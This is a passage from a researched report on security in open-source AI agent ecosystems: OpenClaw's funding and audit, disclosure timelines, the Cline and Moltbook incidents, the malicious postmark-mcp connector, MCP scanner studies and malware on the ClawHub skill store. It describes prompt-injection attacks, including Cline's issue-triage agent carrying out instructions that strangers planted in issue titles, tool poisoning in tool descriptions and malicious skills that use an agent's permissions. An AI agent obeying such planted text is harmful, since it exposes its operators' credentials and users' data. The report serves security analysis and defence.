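Over the following months, Nvidia supplied engineering time. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, added full-time maintainers to work on security and stability, and connected the project to its internal security team. OpenAI provided free use of its models and of Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws and proposes fixes. Other automated checks now catch some weak code before it is merged, and ClawSweeper sorts incoming issues and proposed changes.

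The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, followed in July. Its first paid team had six engineers and four operations staff, according to OpenClaw's announcement. Vincent Koc is the chief architect. An account called vincentkoc, presumably his, had nine credits for finding flaws in OpenClaw in AISLE's February count, second only to AISLE itself.

Six engineers are a great improvement on volunteers with day jobs. But at the spring rate of reports and two hours per report, triage alone would still have occupied four of them. Steinberger wrote that the number of incoming reports had dropped significantly, which matters about as much as the new staff.

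The money may also affect the project's independence. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, but OpenAI is another major donor and employs Steinberger, who still makes the main technical decisions. OpenAI has committed to keeping the project open and independent. The arrangement has helped users' security so far, but much of that help would be hard to replace if OpenAI lost interest.

### Patch the Planet

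OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched a programme called Patch the Planet in June 2026 to deal with the shortage of people who can check and fix flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask the maintainers what kind of help they need. They then search the code with AI models, reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity and compare the result with the project's own trust model. The maintainers receive a report only after these checks, often with a patch, and decide what to merge.

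In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes, 37 of which maintainers had merged by the time it published the results. One maintainer it quoted said that other AI-generated reports were usually right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project." Steinberger made the same complaint, but in Trail of Bits' work a person corrected this kind of error before the report went out.

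The programme has a backlog too. Trail of Bits' running totals show 2,055 issues across 72 codebases. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of them, or 23%, and 1,376 still had no patch.

#### What the audit of OpenClaw found

OpenClaw took part and published a recap in September, *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit Through OpenAI's Patch the Planet Initiative*. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that recap, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities in 27 private advisories: two high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The maintainers fixed all the actionable vulnerabilities in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

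Four kinds of mistake recurred. Invented examples make them easier to follow:

- **Permissions got lost between steps.** A colleague may only ask the agent about the calendar. The agent passes part of the job to a second agent, which doesn't inherit the restriction and can read the mail as well.
- **One thing had several internal names.** The owner blocks a person under their phone number, but another part of the program knows the same person by an account ID and lets them in.
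- **The check and the action didn't match.** The program approves access to one file, and by the time the agent acts, the request leads to a different file.
- **Old access outlived its removal.** The owner removes someone at noon, but a task which that person started at eleven carries on all afternoon with the old permissions.

An ordinary app can have all of these flaws. They are more likely in agents because one request can set off a long chain of actions, and the program has to check who made the request and what that person may do at every step, not just at the start.

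AISLE had found mistakes of the same general kind in February, so the underlying problem remained. But only two of the audit's 24 findings were rated high or critical, compared with ten of AISLE's 15. Different people assigned the ratings, and AISLE had an interest in high ones, but the drop in severity is consistent with seven months of repairs.

### What a project with few users could expect

OpenClaw received this help because it was famous. By late August it had about 388,000 GitHub stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia were building products on it, so they had an interest in making it safer.

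Patch the Planet selects important projects. Its application page reads "Maintain something the world depends on?", and its launch post invites maintainers of critical projects. OpenAI wrote that the first participants support widely used infrastructure. For PHP, a language behind many websites, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort by a coalition of companies and researchers. Neither the form nor the posts set a minimum number of users, but a mail connector with 100 users would not fit any of these descriptions. OSS Scanner is also for critical projects.

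This is a sensible way to ration scarce engineers. Each selected project gets one engineer for a week. At that rate, one engineer would need nearly 2,000 years to cover the 98,408 barely active MCP projects that Chidambaram and colleagues counted. Most of them probably don't deserve a week. Even if only 1% do, the work would take one engineer about 20 years, and somebody would first have to identify those projects.

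A little-used project would also attract fewer reports, because researchers gain less recognition for finding a flaw in it. The maintainer would have less triage to do, but the first person to look closely at the project may be an attacker. Stenberg warned in April that attackers could use the same AI tools as researchers to find flaws before projects had time to fix them.

The developer can use those tools too. OpenAI's Codex Security can scan a whole codebase, check existing reports and draft patches, work that once required a specialist. Security researchers disagree about how far to trust the patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex flaws. The models' patches often blocked only some of the attack routes or changed how the program behaved. Trail of Bits replied that the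 benchmark misrepresents AI patching and published data from its own work. Newer models have come out since, and many flaws in small connectors are simpler than those six. But hobbyists usually don't have experienced engineers to review a model's patches, as Trail of Bits does.

Writing a short trust model takes less work, perhaps an afternoon. It would tell users what the tool does not protect, and help researchers and their AI tools discard bad reports before sending them. Maintainers would still need time to assess the good ones. If each one took two hours, a maintainer with five spare hours a week would need 18 weeks to assess the 45 findings that curl received in a single email.

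## Cline and Moltbook: what happened when researchers reported a flaw

A maintainer who falls behind may not answer a report, and the researcher then has to decide how long to keep the flaw secret. This happened in January 2026 with Cline, an open-source coding agent. The small company that makes it left a serious report unanswered for 39 days. By contrast, the owner of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, fixed a large data leak about three hours after researchers sent the details.

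### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, from an industry foundation for open-source security, recommends this for most projects. It usually goes like this:

1. The researcher finds a private channel, such as a security email address or GitHub's form for private reports. A maintainer can set one up in minutes, but someone then has to read it.
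2. The maintainer acknowledges the report, reproduces the problem and decides whether it is real. This needs a person who is available within days, so a holiday or a busy month at work can stall everything.
3. The maintainer writes a fix in private, tests it and prepares a release. The researcher can supply a patch, but only someone with release rights can ship it.
4. Either of them requests a CVE. This needs no staff, because the researcher can get one from an outside organisation.
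5. The maintainer releases the fix, and both publish the details.

OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to create a vulnerability management team and a list of people to tell before publication. But OpenSSF also notes that groups of one or two people write most open-source code. In a group that small, whoever checks the inbox also has to do the team's work.

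The customary disclosure deadline is 90 days, which GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022) called the industry standard. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) credits Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, with much of the deadline's spread. The 90-day deadline is not a law, although the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets legal deadlines for some reports.

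Project Zero will cut its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, as Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure*. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets deadlines of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, starting in January 2027. Both organisations argue that AI has made it much more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the wait.

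Others are more cautious. OpenAI says in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* that it usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a human process based on trust.

Some companies that Project Zero consulted warned that developers who can't meet a deadline may stop trying. That seems a real risk for hobbyists, since 30 days include only four or five weekends. Anthropic offers a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress, but they have to reply to get it.

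### Cline's 39 days of silence

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers began using an AI agent to sort the issues people posted on the project's GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run commands. A stranger could therefore put instructions in an issue's title and have the agent carry them out. The attacker could then interfere with the automated job that built Cline's nightly test version and steal the tokens for publishing it, which could also publish ordinary releases.

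The researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. In *Clinejection*, he describes testing the first step on his own copy of the project, where the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, followed the planted instruction every time. He reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private form and by email. He then wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on X on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. The only response he lists to any of these messages is a ticket number.

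Khan published on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes. Nobody had acted on the report before then, even though Cline had a security address and advertised its compliance with SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect data. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

The company still had to cancel any tokens that an attacker might have stolen. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working tokens, and he told the company. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. Cline says it had checked a management page that showed no active tokens but did not list the one it needed to revoke.

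At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token, which should no longer have existed, to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw as well. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. One clue was that it came from an ordinary account, whereas earlier releases had come from an automated process that needs no long-lived token.

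According to OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30. The bad release had been up for about eight hours and had been downloaded about 4,000 times. The number of people affected is unknown, since automated systems also download packages and one person may download the same package several times. The incident did not affect Cline's code editor extensions, which are separate products.

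Cline wrote that OpenClaw was legitimate software and posed no security risk. Likhith called it particularly dangerous to install because of its access to the machine. Likhith's case is weak where it cites CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that let a malicious link steal a gateway's token, because the rogue release fetched the latest OpenClaw, which already had the fix. However, that version still had the password-guessing flaw that OpenClaw fixed on 26 February, which would have mattered to anyone who ran it. Cline's assurance was therefore too strong, although neither account reports an attack through these copies. The users were lucky, because whoever held the publishing token could have published a program that stole their passwords.

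### Moltbook's three-hour repair

On Moltbook, AI agents post and comment much as people do on Reddit. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, according to *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Schlicht said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and that AI had built it to his design.

Three days later, the security company Wiz looked around the site as an ordinary visitor and found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. This is normal for Supabase, the database service Moltbook used, as long as the owner turns on rules about who may read which records. Moltbook lacked those rules, so the key opened everything. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists what was exposed:

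- 1.5 million agent tokens, each of which let its holder post as that agent. They belonged to only about 17,000 human owners.
- 35,000 email addresses.
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI accounts.

Visitors could also edit any post. Thousands of agents read the site, so an attacker could have used a single popular post to send them all a prompt injection.

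Wiz messaged Schlicht on X at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and sent the details at 22:06. The first fix, at 23:29, protected the tokens but left the private conversations open. Wiz kept checking and found that outsiders could still change posts and that another table of email addresses was exposed. Schlicht's team closed the last gap at 01:00, after four rounds of fixes.

The response may have been slower than Wiz's timeline suggests. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security lead named in OpenClaw's early policy, found the same flaw independently. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) reports that he sent Schlicht instructions and heard nothing for a day. O'Reilly said two short database commands would have turned on the protection.

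Moltbook handled its report much better than Cline did, although the accounts mention no formal process at Moltbook. The first repair was incomplete in both cases. Wiz tested each of Moltbook's fixes from outside, while Cline relied on its own dashboard even after an explicit warning that the tokens still worked. Moltbook's flaw was also easier to fix for all users, because the site ran on one database. But Schlicht could not cancel the OpenAI keys in the leaked messages, which only OpenAI or the keys' owners could do.

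### Publishing when nobody answers

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on a maintainer who hasn't responded and lets users protect themselves, but it can also help attackers. In the post, Khan told Cline's users to turn off automatic updates until the company had dealt with the problem, but also described how the attack worked.

The timeline partly supports Khan's decision to publish. He found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly build between 31 January and 3 February, with traces that resembled his own publicly available testing tool, so someone may have broken in about a week before he published. It is still unclear when the thief took the token used on 17 February, so publication could have contributed to the theft. But the thief could not have used the token if Cline had revoked the right one.

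Khan waited 39 days before publishing, well short of the usual 90. Mindgard, another security company, had waited 83 days with a different Cline flaw, according to the dates in *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025). Khan's decision seems defensible because he had sent messages on four separate dates and Cline claimed five million installs. He could first have published a warning without the method, but that might have gained little time because the settings of Cline's automation were public. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

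Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, arguing that secrecy matters much less now that attackers can ask their own models to find flaws.

This argument is more convincing for famous projects than for obscure ones. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Holt (2026) replied that just because a model could find a flaw in a small project doesn't mean anyone is looking. He expected only a few days' notice, not 90, since a release takes him hours and he has to test it. Stanley (2026) agreed, and said his own view came from working on large, popular projects. A public report may be what first draws an attacker's attention to a mail connector with 100 users.

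#### Asking a coordinator

A researcher can also ask CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to step in. It considers a case when a maintainer hasn't replied for about two weeks, according to its guidance for reporters. It then tries to reach the maintainer itself. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists.

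If Khan had gone to CERT/CC on 15 January, publication would have been due around 1 March, three weeks after the actual date. The extra time would have helped only if Cline had answered CERT/CC. Cline might have done so, because a message from a known institution is harder to mistake for spam. If it had not, the flaw would have gone unfixed for longer.

CERT/CC can decline cases and may have to decline more. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard shows 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. Some of the other 1,452 reports were only days old, so not all of them had been ignored. But from January, Anthropic aims to send reports to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, and other companies could add to the caseload.

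#### Withdrawing the package

A registry such as npm can withdraw a package without waiting for its maintainer, which suits malicious releases. Cline's deprecation of version 2.3.0 only warned people about it, but a separate OSV record lists that version as malware, which lets security tools block it. Withdrawal is harder to justify for an honest mistake in a useful tool, because its users may have no replacement. It also doesn't affect copies already installed.

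In January, npm would have had no reason to withdraw Cline, because the package was clean and the flaw was in the company's automation on GitHub. Cancelling the publishing tokens would have been the useful emergency measure, but npm would first have needed to know about the report.

If a tool's maintainer doesn't respond, a sensible default is for the researcher to keep trying privately for two weeks and then contact a coordinator. Evidence of an attack is a good reason to publish sooner, since secrecy then mainly keeps users uninformed.

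### Why a fix may not reach users

Cline's clean release, like OpenClaw's fixes, protected only the people who installed it. Users of the command-line tool had to check their version and update it themselves. Likhith notes that updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw; that took a separate command. Anyone who missed the announcement could still have had OpenClaw on their computer months later, without ever having asked for it.

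Suppose a small tool has 1,000 users, and each week one in ten of those still on the flawed version updates. After four weeks, 656 would still have the flaw. Automatic updates would reach most of them sooner but would deliver a malicious release just as quickly, which is why Khan told people to turn them off. Likhith's company sells a check that holds back new packages for two days by default. That would have kept version 2.3.0 out, but it would also delay an urgent fix unless someone made an exception.

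Many small developers can't warn their users directly either, because a registry counts downloads but doesn't give the developer users' names or addresses. Moltbook did have its users' email addresses, though it had failed to protect them.

Forks, which are copies of a project's code that other people can change, can also delay fixes. Snyk, a security company, counted about 6,900 forks of Cline. Most are probably inactive, but a fork that someone still uses gets a fix only when its owner adds it. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the delay between a fix in the original project and its adoption by products built on that project's code.

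The delay matters more now because a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old code with the new. Silvanovich advises assuming that they can do this almost immediately, and Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a patch. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. Anthropic's approach seems better for little-used tools, since fewer attackers are likely to be studying their updates.

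OpenSSF's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* suggests automating both the report and the fix for common flaws that affect too many projects to contact by hand. This would save maintainers work, but they would still have to accept the change and release it. A developer can also have a tool check for a newer version at startup and notify the user, which takes little code. If the maintainer has abandoned the project, there will be no newer version, and users are safest if they uninstall the tool and cancel every credential they gave it.

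## postmark-mcp and the thousands of small MCP servers

Coordinated disclosure works only if the maintainer wants to fix the flaw. In September 2025 an independent developer updated postmark-mcp, a small email connector, so that it copied users' outgoing mail to an outside address. When researchers asked about it, the developer deleted the package without replying.

Researchers described postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Many more servers have unintentional flaws, though survey estimates of how many vary widely.

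### One line in version 1.0.16

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an official MCP server on GitHub. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) explains that another developer copied this code and uploaded it to npm under the same name. The name was available because Postmark had never published its server there, as it later confirmed.

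Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September. About fifteen harmless versions followed. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that BCC'd an outside address on every email the agent sent. Recipients can't see BCC addresses, and the agent received the usual confirmation that the message was sent.

The security company Koi sells software that monitors packages for changes in behaviour, which flagged the new version. By the time Koi published its findings on 25 September, the package had disappeared from npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed it as malware the next day. But existing installations kept working, so anyone who missed the news went on sending copies of their email to a stranger.

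The number of victims is unknown. The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 total downloads. Koi reported 1,500 a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the connector, sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi counted every download as a separate organisation and assumed that a fifth were active. As with Cline's rogue release, downloads overstate the number of users, so the real number could be much lower.

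#### Why the clean versions did not protect anyone

By Snyk's dates, postmark-mcp was harmless for about two days, whereas Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. A developer can publish fifteen versions in an afternoon, so a long version list can give a false impression of steady maintenance. Users probably relied more on Postmark's name and on the developer's account, which had 31 other packages and appeared to belong to a real software engineer in Paris.

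A longer track record would not have helped much. Checking version 1.0.15 does not show what 1.0.16 will do, yet the update keeps the same name, permissions and access to the user's Postmark token. A narrower token would not have stopped the theft, because the connector needed permission to send mail, and that normally includes adding a BCC. A user who approved each email would also have missed the BCC, because the connector added it after the agent made its request.

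Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe. A two-day hold on new releases would not have been enough, because eight days passed before Koi's report. Postmark could have prevented the impersonation with little effort by publishing its own connector on npm first. It could also block the outside address once it knew about it, because every copied email went through its service.

MCP servers often change after people install them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry, a public list of these servers, as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were probably harmless edits to descriptions, but 370 servers had moved to a different internet host, and the protocol does not notify users when that happens. Kraishan thinks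 most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record what a server's tools do, so a change like the one in postmark-mcp would not appear there.

Impersonation has continued. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package that used a name similar to that of the official connector for the Postgres database. When installed, it sent the name of the user's computer to an outsider.

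### mcp-remote, an honest mistake

mcp-remote is a small program that lets AI apps use connectors on other machines when the apps themselves support only local ones. Its main maintainer is Glen Maddern. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514, with a severity of 9.6 out of 10.

When mcp-remote connects to a server that requires a login, the server sends it the address of a web page to open. mcp-remote did not check this address properly, so a malicious server could send a disguised command and run it on the user's computer. An attacker could run any command on Windows but had less control on macOS and Linux. Maddern fixed the flaw promptly in version 0.1.16. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the official CVE record, listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

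This honest mistake in mcp-remote could have done more damage than the malicious line in postmark-mcp, which only copied mail. But an attacker first had to get the user to connect to a hostile server or intercept an unencrypted connection. Users of the two packages also got opposite advice, because updating made mcp-remote safe but had made postmark-mcp dangerous.

Maddern's project had become important but was not well staffed. JFrog found it recommended in Cloudflare's official documentation and in a guide from the login company Auth0. Yet the project's own introduction, reproduced on Pkg Stats' *@thespeakup/mcp-remote*, describes it as "a working proof-of-concept" that users should consider experimental. That page is for a temporary copy of mcp-remote, which its publisher released while waiting for the original to include a login fix. An undated snapshot on SkillsIndex's *mcp-remote* shows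 111 open issues and no changes for three months. Many of those issues may be minor, and Maddern handled the critical one well, but a maintainer who can deal with an emergency may still not have time for everything else.

More staff would help mcp-remote but would not have stopped postmark-mcp. Code scanners have a similar limit because they look for known unsafe patterns, and adding a BCC is valid code that many legitimate programs contain. Surveys that rely on them therefore mostly measure carelessness.

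### Who maintains the connectors

Most connectors belong to individuals. Of the 28,325 projects that Chidambaram and colleagues classified, 21,548 (76%) were in personal accounts. Email was the main subject of 582 projects.

Estimates of team size depend on which projects researchers count. AgentRank's *State of the MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found a median of one contributor across 25,750 projects identified by keyword search in March 2026. Hasan and colleagues found a median of two. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) reports a median of four, but its median project has 156 stars, compared with one star for the median server in Kraishan's data. A typical connector therefore probably has one or two developers.

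According to AgentRank, 41.8% of the projects had not changed for more than 180 days, but only 1.4% carried GitHub's label for archived projects. The other inactive projects look much like maintained ones. A small connector may be unchanged because it is finished, but if someone finds a flaw in it, there may be nobody left to fix it.

Connectors in the official registry are more active. The median project there had last changed about 16 days before Kraishan's count. Developers who register a connector probably care more about it than those who leave an experiment on GitHub, and the registry's records go back only to September 2025.

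### What the scans found

Five studies have measured the security of connectors on a large scale. Two are by academic researchers, one by Hasan and colleagues and one by Kraishan. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), written for the security company Astrix, studied credentials. The other two came from Trend Micro, also a security company. Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All* searched for flaws and AI-written code, and TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* compared the flaws with the connectors' popularity.

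| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 servers, mid-2025 | A general code scanner and a specialised MCP scanner | 7.2% with general vulnerabilities, 5.5% with tool poisoning |
| Skverer | 5,205 GitHub projects, 2025 | A language model read each project's introduction | 88% need credentials, 53% rely on long-lived keys or tokens, 8.5% use OAuth |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 GitHub projects | AI agents looked for flaws, and people checked 438 of the results | 93 of 2,287 sampled findings exploitable (4.1%) |
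| TrendAI | 9,695 servers, November 2025 to March 2026 | Matched issues from the earlier audit with stars, activity and badges | 2,259 servers (23%) with issues |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers, August 2026 | A pattern scanner, with 414 manual checks | 11.1% flagged for serious weaknesses, about 7.6% after correction |

Tool poisoning, in the first row, means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. It is a form of prompt injection that takes effect as soon as the agent reads its list of tools.

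#### Credentials

About 30% of the downloaded projects in Skverer's sample were not real MCP servers, so the percentages probably describe only around 3,600 servers. The model read the projects' introductions, not their code. Skverer writes that the model probably misjudged whether some servers needed credentials at all, and it could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of them.

The main comparison is more reliable than those problems suggest. Even if every connector of unknown type used OAuth, the OAuth share would be about 35%, still well below the 53% that use long-lived keys or tokens. Not all developers who used long-lived keys or tokens were careless, since some services don't offer OAuth.

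#### AI-written code

Oliveira and Fiser found activity by AI bots, such as GitHub Copilot, in the contributor records of 8.3% of projects. Contributor records don't reveal when developers paste in AI-written code under their own names, so the researchers also looked for features typical of AI-written code, including emojis, decorative boxes and excessive error handling. They estimated that at least 20% of projects contained AI-written code. Each feature is weak evidence, since human developers also use emojis in their code. AI bot activity on GitHub rose nearly sixfold between January and October 2025, so the share is probably higher now.

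It is less clear whether AI made the connectors less secure. Signs of AI-written code appeared in 42.6% of the 68 projects with confirmed exploitable flaws, about twice the overall estimate. But contributor records show that AI bots had worked on only 3% of those 68 projects, against 8.3% overall. That 3% is only two projects, too few to settle the question. The higher rate of AI signs may partly reflect project size, because larger projects have more code in which both emojis and mistakes can appear. In Kraishan's study, larger projects were much more likely to have serious findings.

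### Why the rates disagree

The biggest difference is in what counts as a flaw. Many connectors accept requests without a login. Kraishan treats this as serious when the server is open to the network, and it accounts for most of the 7.6%. Without it, the corrected rate would be about 0.7%. Oliveira and Fiser left out missing logins because most MCP servers don't require a login. In TrendAI's count, 5,832 of 9,695 servers (60%) had some issue, but for 3,573 of them the only issue was a missing login. Either choice can be reasonable, because a missing login matters little when only the user's own computer can reach the connector, but a great deal when the connector is on the public internet.

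The studies also count different things. Oliveira and Fiser's 4.1% is the share of suspected flaws that were real, not the share of projects that were vulnerable, but they apply it to all 19,000 projects and estimate that about 770 are vulnerable. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 suspected flaws gives about 610 real ones, and the number of vulnerable projects would be lower because some had several. The true number could be higher, though, because an AI agent rejected 1,849 of the sampled findings before anyone reviewed them, and some of those may have been real.

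TrendAI calls the issues behind its 23% figure confirmed, but they come from the earlier audit, in which people had reviewed only 438 findings by hand. Those reviewers cannot have confirmed all 4,982 issues in the second study, so the 23% is better read as the share of servers that an automated audit flagged.

#### How false alarms change a rate

Kraishan reports that the scanner flagged 152 of 14,353 servers (1.06%) for command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run a command hidden in ordinary input, as in mcp-remote. Kraishan checked 42 of the command-injection alerts by hand and judged only seven (17%) to be real. Applying that share to all the flagged servers lowers the rate to about 0.18%, or 25 servers.

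Other scanners are more accurate. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports four false alarms among 41 flagged servers, so about 90% of its alerts were real. At that rate, about 137 of Kraishan's 152 alerts would be real.

| Share of alerts that are real | Servers with a real flaw | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 152 | 1.06% |
| 90% | 137 | 0.95% |
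| 17% (Kraishan's check) | 25 | 0.18% |

The corrected figure is also uncertain. With only 42 alerts checked, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.32%, and one person made all the judgements. The correction removes false alarms but does not add the flaws the scanner missed. Two of 120 files without alerts had a real problem. For reasons like these, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) treats its own scanner's alerts only as potential issues.

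Scanner differences probably also explain much of the disagreement over tool poisoning. Hasan and colleagues reported it in 5.5% of servers, which would be about 790 servers in Kraishan's sample, but Kraishan found none. Kraishan's scanner looked for obvious hidden instructions and would miss disguised ones, while a more sensitive scanner may flag harmless text, such as a request to call one tool before another. Hasan and colleagues also collected their servers more than a year earlier. Obvious tool poisoning seems to be rare in the official registry, but nobody knows how common the disguised kind is.

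#### Companies with something to sell

Koi, Astrix and Trend Micro all sell protection against the dangers they describe. Koi's post ends by recommending its product, and Skverer's post announces a free tool and promotes a paid one. Selling these products gives the companies a reason to choose alarming headlines, but it doesn't make their data wrong. Oliveira and Fiser reported that their own AI agents had low accuracy, which is more useful than reporting a large number of unchecked flaws.

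### Does popularity predict security?

TrendAI found that the average number of issues per server hardly changed with popularity, so choosing the connector with the most stars would probably do little to protect a user who can't read code. Projects with more development activity or a directory's verification badge had no fewer issues.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. If most of the alerts were false, they could hide a real difference between popular and obscure connectors. TrendAI also appears to have averaged only over servers with at least one issue, so the average would not show how likely a given server is to have any.

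Kraishan's more informative analysis found that the scanner flagged 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers for serious weaknesses, compared with 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth. Between those groups, the rate rose and fell without a clear pattern. Among servers of the same size and age, the odds of a serious finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers tend to contain more code, which raises the odds again. Stars are therefore some guide to a server's security, but not enough to choose a connector by. Recent maintenance made no clear difference.

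One commercial vendor in TrendAI's study had 77 issues across seven connectors, which gave agents access to corporate finance and personnel systems. An individual developer of cryptocurrency tools had 101 issues across 13 connectors. The counts are unconfirmed, but they suggest that employing professional programmers doesn't prevent such issues.

The people who write the templates and frameworks for connectors could do more than any single maintainer. Kraishan traces most of the open servers to a few settings that developers copy from those templates and frameworks, which accept connections from every network, accept requests from any website, and turn off the login. Safer defaults would protect new connectors without extra work by their developers. Existing connectors would keep the old settings until someone updated them, and in AgentRank's count four in ten had not changed in at least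 six months.

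## ClawHub: what store review catches and misses

OpenClaw's team runs ClawHub, the public store for OpenClaw skills. When the store opened in January 2026, a developer needed only a text file and a week-old GitHub account to publish a skill, according to Snyk (2026). Nobody reviewed skills before users could install them.

Hobbyists could share a useful skill on ClawHub within minutes. Such fast publishing also suited attackers, because an installed skill can use all of the agent's permissions, for instance to run commands or send messages from the user's accounts. It can also write to the agent's memory, so removing the skill may not undo its effects.

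ClawHub soon had too many skills for a small team to read. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that it had fewer than 2,000 skills in January and 50,000 in April.

### The February campaign

On 1 February Koi, the company that exposed postmark-mcp, found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub. They had names like "solana-wallet-tracker" and "youtube-summarize-pro". According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of them listed a fake prerequisite that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. A few accounts did much of the publishing. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, described one publisher with 314 skills.

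Other counts soon followed, and they differ widely. Koi (2026) updated its figure two weeks later. The security companies Bitdefender (*Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads*), Antiy (*ClawHavoc*) and Snyk also published counts. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia later published the store's own verdicts in *ClawHub Security Signals*.

| Source | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
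|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 of 2,857 (12%) | Skills on ClawHub that day |
| Snyk, 5 February | 76 of 3,984 (2%) | Skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, another store, that people confirmed as malicious |
| Bitdefender, first week of February | About 17% | The skills it analysed |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 of more than 10,700 (about 8%) | Skills found as the store grew |
| Antiy, after the first removals | At least 1,184 | Everything ever uploaded, including deleted skills |
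| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 206 of 67,453 (0.3%) | Skills that ClawHub itself judged malicious |

Koi counted 341 malicious skills that a visitor could find on ClawHub on one day, while Antiy counted 1,184 across the store's whole upload history. Antiy also reported that 3,498 skills remained after the removals. Many of the 1,184 were no longer in the store by then, so it would be wrong to divide 1,184 by 3,498 and conclude that a third of the store was malicious.

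Every row is the publisher's own count, and all but the last come from companies that sell security products. Snyk's is probably the most cautious of the February figures because people checked the results. Its scan had flagged 534 skills for critical problems, but these included mistakes by honest authors, such as leaving a password in the text.

The harm is harder to measure. Tencent's timeline lists 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but an installation doesn't mean the attack worked. A high rank in the store wasn't good evidence of real users either, because people could manipulate ClawHub's rankings through a flaw that the security company Silverfort found in March.

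### The checks ClawHub added

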